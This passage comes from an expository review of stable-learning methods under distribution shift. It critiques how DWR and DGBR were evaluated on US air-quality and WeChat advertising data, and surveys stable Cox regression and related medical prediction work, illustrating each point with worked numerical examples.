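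Conversely, the analyst can mistake a stable feature for a noisy one, because a stable feature can have a coefficient near zero, as in the earlier example of blood pressure and mortality. The validation sets would then vary blood pressure, and the errors would change for reasons unrelated to any unstable feature. The analyst also needs some setting of the penalties to find the noisy features, before having chosen one.

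Knowledge of the subject could avoid this circularity. A doctor might identify the ward or the referring clinic as a feature whose role is likely to differ elsewhere. The analyst could then vary that feature regardless of its coefficient, though this would test only the shifts that someone had thought of.

### Air quality in ten US states

In 2020, Kuang and colleagues tuned DWR on real environments. Using records from the US Environmental Protection Agency's air-quality database, they predicted PM10, the concentration of airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, from temperature, humidity, pressure, wind speed and wind direction. They trained every model on State 1, validated it on States 1 to 4, and tested it on all ten states in the data.

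Tuning on outcomes from other environments avoids the circularity, because nobody has to guess which features are unstable, but it gives up the agnostic setting. Four of the ten test states had also influenced the choice of penalties, so only the other six were new to the procedure. An analyst with labelled data from four states could also train an ordinary regression on all four, or use invariant risk minimisation, but the study doesn't compare DWR with either option.

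Four validation states are also few for the size of the search. DWR has four penalties, and trying five values for each (0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100) gives 625 settings. A standard deviation estimated from four numbers is imprecise. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 39 per cent of the true value. Some of the 625 settings will therefore look stable by luck. Precise tuning may matter less than this suggests, at least for the decorrelation penalty. On simulated data, both errors fell as its multiplier rose to 10 and increased only slightly beyond that.

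Kuang and colleagues compared DWR with ridge regression, the lasso (whose penalty could be set to zero, which makes it least squares) and a variant of the lasso that avoids giving weight to several correlated features at once. They measured each state's distance from State 1 by adding up the absolute differences between the mean values of the features. DWR predicted worse than these baselines in states close to State 1, but its relative performance improved with distance, and it predicted better in the most distant states. Over all ten states, it had the lowest stability error.

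Kuang and colleagues attribute the losses in nearby states to the variance that weighting adds. In those states the training distribution was already close to the test distribution, and the weights moved the data away from both. The derivation of DWR suggests a second reason: an unstable feature can be a useful substitute for an omitted term as long as the correlations stay the same, and weighting removes that substitute. More training data would reduce the variance but would not solve this second problem.

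The pattern fits the theory, but the distance is a rough measure of shift. It compares only means, as Kuang and colleagues acknowledge, whereas DWR is meant to protect against changes in correlation. Two states with the same average temperature and humidity have a distance of zero on these features even if humid days are hot in one and cold in the other. The feature with the largest numbers also dominates the sum unless the features are first put on a common scale.

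The data probably satisfy one assumption of DWR and violate another. DWR addresses errors from a misspecified linear model, and a linear model based on the weather is almost certainly misspecified. If wind direction enters in degrees, for example, 1 and 359 are at opposite ends of the scale although the wind is nearly the same. But DWR also assumes that the data contain all the stable features, and the weather variables leave out traffic, industry and dust from dry soil, so two states with identical weather can have very different amounts of PM10. No weights based on the weather can correct for that, so DWR's advantage in distant states must come from the part of the shift that the recorded features explain, or from some other effect of weighting.

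### An advertisement on WeChat

The main test of DGBR on real data used responses to an advertisement for Longchamp handbags that ran on the Chinese social app WeChat in September 2015. The campaign targeted young women. Kuang and colleagues had 14,891 "likes" and 93,108 "dislikes", so 13.8 per cent of the responses were likes. The features described the user's age and gender, number of friends, type of phone and app settings, such as whether strangers could see the user's photo album.

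They split every non-binary feature at its mean, and kept only features that were 1 for between 20 and 80 per cent of users. This filter was meant to make overlap more plausible, but it checks each feature separately, and overlap concerns combinations of features. Two features that are each 1 for half the users pass the filter even if they are always equal, in which case no weights can make them independent.

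The first experiment used real users but an artificial shift. Kuang and colleagues chose four features that had no association with the outcome and used biased selection to create an association, with a bias rate of 0.6 in training and various rates in the tests. For example, if one such feature is 1 for half the users, and selection keeps a user with probability 0.6 when the feature equals the outcome and 0.4 otherwise, the share of likes becomes 19 per cent where the feature is 1 and 10 per cent where it is 0. DGBR gave the most stable predictions. This agrees with the simulations but provides little evidence about whether such a bias arises in practice.

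The second experiment used age, a difference that exists among real users. The models learned from users aged 20 to 29 and predicted the responses of four groups, aged 20 to 29, 30 to 39, 40 to 49 and 50 or over. DGBR did about as well as the baselines in the youngest group and had the lowest error in the three older groups. However, its stability error across the four groups was worse than that of the baselines.

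A method can beat another in every new environment and still be less stable by this measure. In an invented example, a baseline has errors of 0.36, 0.38, 0.38 and 0.38 in the four groups, and a second model has errors of 0.36, 0.33, 0.31 and 0.30. The second model is never worse, but its stability error is 0.026, compared with 0.010 for the baseline, because unexpectedly good results raise stability error just as bad ones do.

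### When the outcome rate changes

Kuang and colleagues attribute the poor stability error to differences in the share of likes between the age groups. When they resampled each group so that 13.8 per cent of its responses were likes, DGBR outperformed the baselines.

The error measure is part of the explanation. If a model has no useful information except the exact share of likes in a group, $q$, and predicts that share for every user, its root mean square error is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. This error is 0.22 when 5 per cent of users like the advertisement, 0.34 at 13.8 per cent and 0.40 at 20 per cent. The model makes the best possible prediction in each group, but its error still changes because some groups are harder to predict than others. Stability error therefore combines the model's faults with differences in unavoidable noise. Subtracting the error of a model trained within each group would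 separate the two, if there were enough labelled data to train one.

The other part concerns the assumption behind reweighting, which is that $P(Y\mid X)$ is the same across age groups. The share of likes can differ between these groups for two reasons. Older users may have different phones, settings and numbers of friends, but respond in the same way as younger users with the same features. This is covariate shift, and a predictor that has learned the stable relation remains right. Alternatively, a woman of 45 may be less interested in a handbag for young women than a woman of 25 with the same phone and settings. Then $P(Y\mid X)$ differs between the groups unless age is among the features, and including age would not help much here because every user in the training sample is in their twenties. If the chance of a like falls from 20 to 8 per cent between otherwise identical users, a predictor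 that is right for the younger group is 12 percentage points too high for the older one. Balancing the features of the younger users does not change this gap.

Holding the share of likes fixed does not cleanly remove the second problem, and it can introduce that problem into data that did not have it. Suppose the chance of a like is 30 per cent when $S=1$ and 10 per cent when $S=0$, in every group, so one predictor is right for all of them. Half of the younger users and 80 per cent of the older ones have $S=1$, which makes the shares of likes 20 and 26 per cent. If an evaluator discards some of the older group's likes to bring its share down to 20 per cent, the chances in that group fall to about 23 per cent when $S=1$ and 7 per cent when $S=0$, and the predictor is no longer right for older users.

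The adjusted comparison helps show how well DGBR handles changes in the features when the outcome rate stays the same. It doesn't show how well DGBR would work for an advertiser, because an advertiser can't choose future users by their responses. If someone knows the outcome rate in the new population and believes the odds have changed by a constant factor, correcting the predicted odds is more suitable than balancing.

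The WeChat tests used the same three baselines as the simulations of DGBR. Kuang and colleagues compared only logistic models because DGBR is one, and argued that researchers could add balancing to other predictors. Restricting the comparison this way isolates the effect of balancing reasonably well. A company that wants the most reliable forecast would also want to know how DGBR compares with methods such as boosted decision trees, which can find interactions without an autoencoder.

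### Survival and other medical data

The developers of these methods ran both of the tests above, and chose the datasets, shifts, baselines and tuning rules. The empirical support that Xu and colleagues cite for independence weighting likewise comes from papers led by Shen, Kuang and Zhang. A tuning rule designed around one method may suit it better than its rivals, though that doesn't make the results wrong. The methods could be tested on problems that their designers did not construct, such as medical prediction, where models often have to work at hospitals that supplied no data.

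Much of this work concerns survival times, for which ordinary regression is unsuitable because many patients are still alive when a study ends. The standard tool is Cox regression, which assumes that a patient with features $x$ has a risk of dying at time $t$ of $h_0(t)\,e^{x\beta}$, where $h_0$ is a baseline risk common to all patients. At each death, the model compares the patient who died with everyone still under observation. If three patients remain and their values of $e^{x\beta}$ are 3, 1 and 1, the first has a 0.6 probability of being the next to die. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied stable learning to this model in *Stable Cox regression for survival analysis under distribution shifts*. Several of them, including Xu, He and Cui, had worked on earlier stable learning methods.

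The logic of independence weights carries over to Cox regression with little change. Give patient $i$ the weight $W_i$, and choose $\beta$ to maximise

$$\sum_{i\,\text{died}}W_i\Bigl[x_i\beta-\log\sum_{j\,\text{at risk}}W_j\,e^{x_j\beta}\Bigr],$$

where the inner sum covers everyone under observation when patient $i$ died. Suppose the weights make an unstable feature $V$ independent of the stable features $S$ at the start of the study. One might worry that the balance is lost as patients die, since those with a high risk leave first. But if survival depends on $V$ only through $S$, and dropping out of the study doesn't depend on $V$, then $V$ remains independent of $S$ among the survivors. At every death, the weighted average of $V$ is the same for the patients who die as for those at risk. With unlimited data, $V$ therefore gets a coefficient of zero, even if the model omits an interaction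 between, say, tumour stage and age.

As in the linear case, the guarantee requires a very large sample. This is likely to be a bigger problem for survival data, because the precision of a Cox regression depends mainly on the number of deaths, not the number of patients.

Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, study how changes in hospital records over time make risk models less accurate. They also reweight patients, but their weights reduce the difference between periods, using data from several environments. This makes the method closer to ordinary covariate-shift correction than to global balancing. The requirement for such data is realistic, because a hospital usually knows when it created each record.

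*Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) needs no individual records from the population in which doctors will use the model, but does use summary figures from published studies. It uses them to approximate a broad reference population, then shifts the training data towards that population. For example, if 30 per cent of a training cohort had advanced tumours and the published studies together suggested 45 per cent, weights of $0.45/0.30=1.5$ for advanced tumours and $0.55/0.70\approx0.79$ for the rest would match that share. The effective sample size would be 90 per cent of the original. Reweighting to make dozens of correlated features independent would reduce it far more, but wouldn't depend on whether the published patients resemble future ones.

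The study also judges its models differently. It trains models in four cohorts, tests them on patients from outside cohorts who had surgery alone, and reports decision curves, which measure the benefit of acting on a prediction. If doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold $t$, the net benefit is

$$\frac{\text{true positives}}{n}-\frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

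Suppose a model flags 300 of 1,000 patients at a threshold of 20 per cent, and 120 of them later have a recurrence. The net benefit is $0.12-0.18\times0.25=0.075$. A difference in root mean square error matters to these patients only if it moves some of their predicted risks across the threshold. The WeChat and air-quality studies don't measure the consequences of decisions, so the practical value of their gains is hard to judge.

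An alternative to looking for stable features is to prepare for the worst case. *Distributionally Robust Learning in Survival Analysis* describes a version of Cox regression that protects against the most harmful distribution within a certain distance of the training data. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The analyst need not assume that any feature is stable, but has to choose how large a distance to allow, which is another tuning problem that can't be solved with the training data alone. Too small a distance excludes the next hospital, and too large a distance makes the model overly conservative.

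Because each approach needs different information, a fair comparison requires common datasets and a common tuning rule. *Evaluating Domain Generalization for Survival Analysis in Clinical Studies* (2022) benchmarks four domain generalisation methods, which are meant to work on populations absent from training. The task is to predict events such as death or disease progression from patients' characteristics at the start of treatment. The benchmark was motivated by the focus of most earlier research on image classification. A similar benchmark would be suitable for testing independence weights, provided that the tuning rule uses no outcomes from the test populations.

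### Which shifts occur in real data

Tests on real data check both whether a method handles covariate shift and whether covariate shift is what happened. *Beyond reweighting* addresses the second question. It uses collections of randomised experiments from several sites to examine why the measured effect of a treatment differs between them. Part of the difference may arise because the participants differ in their recorded features, and the rest because participants with similar features respond differently.

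An invented example shows how to separate covariate shift from a change in the response. At the first site, a treatment raises a test score by 2 points for younger participants and 6 for older ones, and half the participants are older, so the average effect is 4 points. At the second site, the effects are 3 and 8 points, and three quarters of the participants are older, so the average is 6.75. If only the age mix had changed, the average would have been $0.25\times2+0.75\times6=5$. Covariate shift therefore accounts for 1 point of the 2.75-point difference, and a change in the response at a given age accounts for the other 1.75.

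*Beyond reweighting* finds that covariate shift cannot fully explain the differences between sites, because the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ also changes. The evidence concerns treatment effects, so it doesn't show how often the assumption fails for predictors of outcomes such as survival or pollution. But randomised experiments are a favourable case, because treatment is assigned at random at each site. Observational records have further sources of change, such as different diagnosis and admission practices.

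*Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* cites work by Nguyen and colleagues which found that when the relation between features and outcome changes a great deal, ridge regression may fail to generalise even with infinite data from the old population. Independence weights can't reflect such a change because they are computed from the training features alone.

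However, the main finding of *Beyond reweighting* is that the visible shift in $X$ helps to predict the invisible shift in $Y$ given $X$. A hospital that has not yet observed any outcomes could therefore use unlabelled records of its own patients to judge how far to trust a model from elsewhere. The finding also complicates the result from the ten states, where DWR did best far from its training data. If larger shifts in the features tend to come with larger changes in the relation between features and outcome, then the central assumption of reweighting is least likely to hold in the environments where reweighting could help most.
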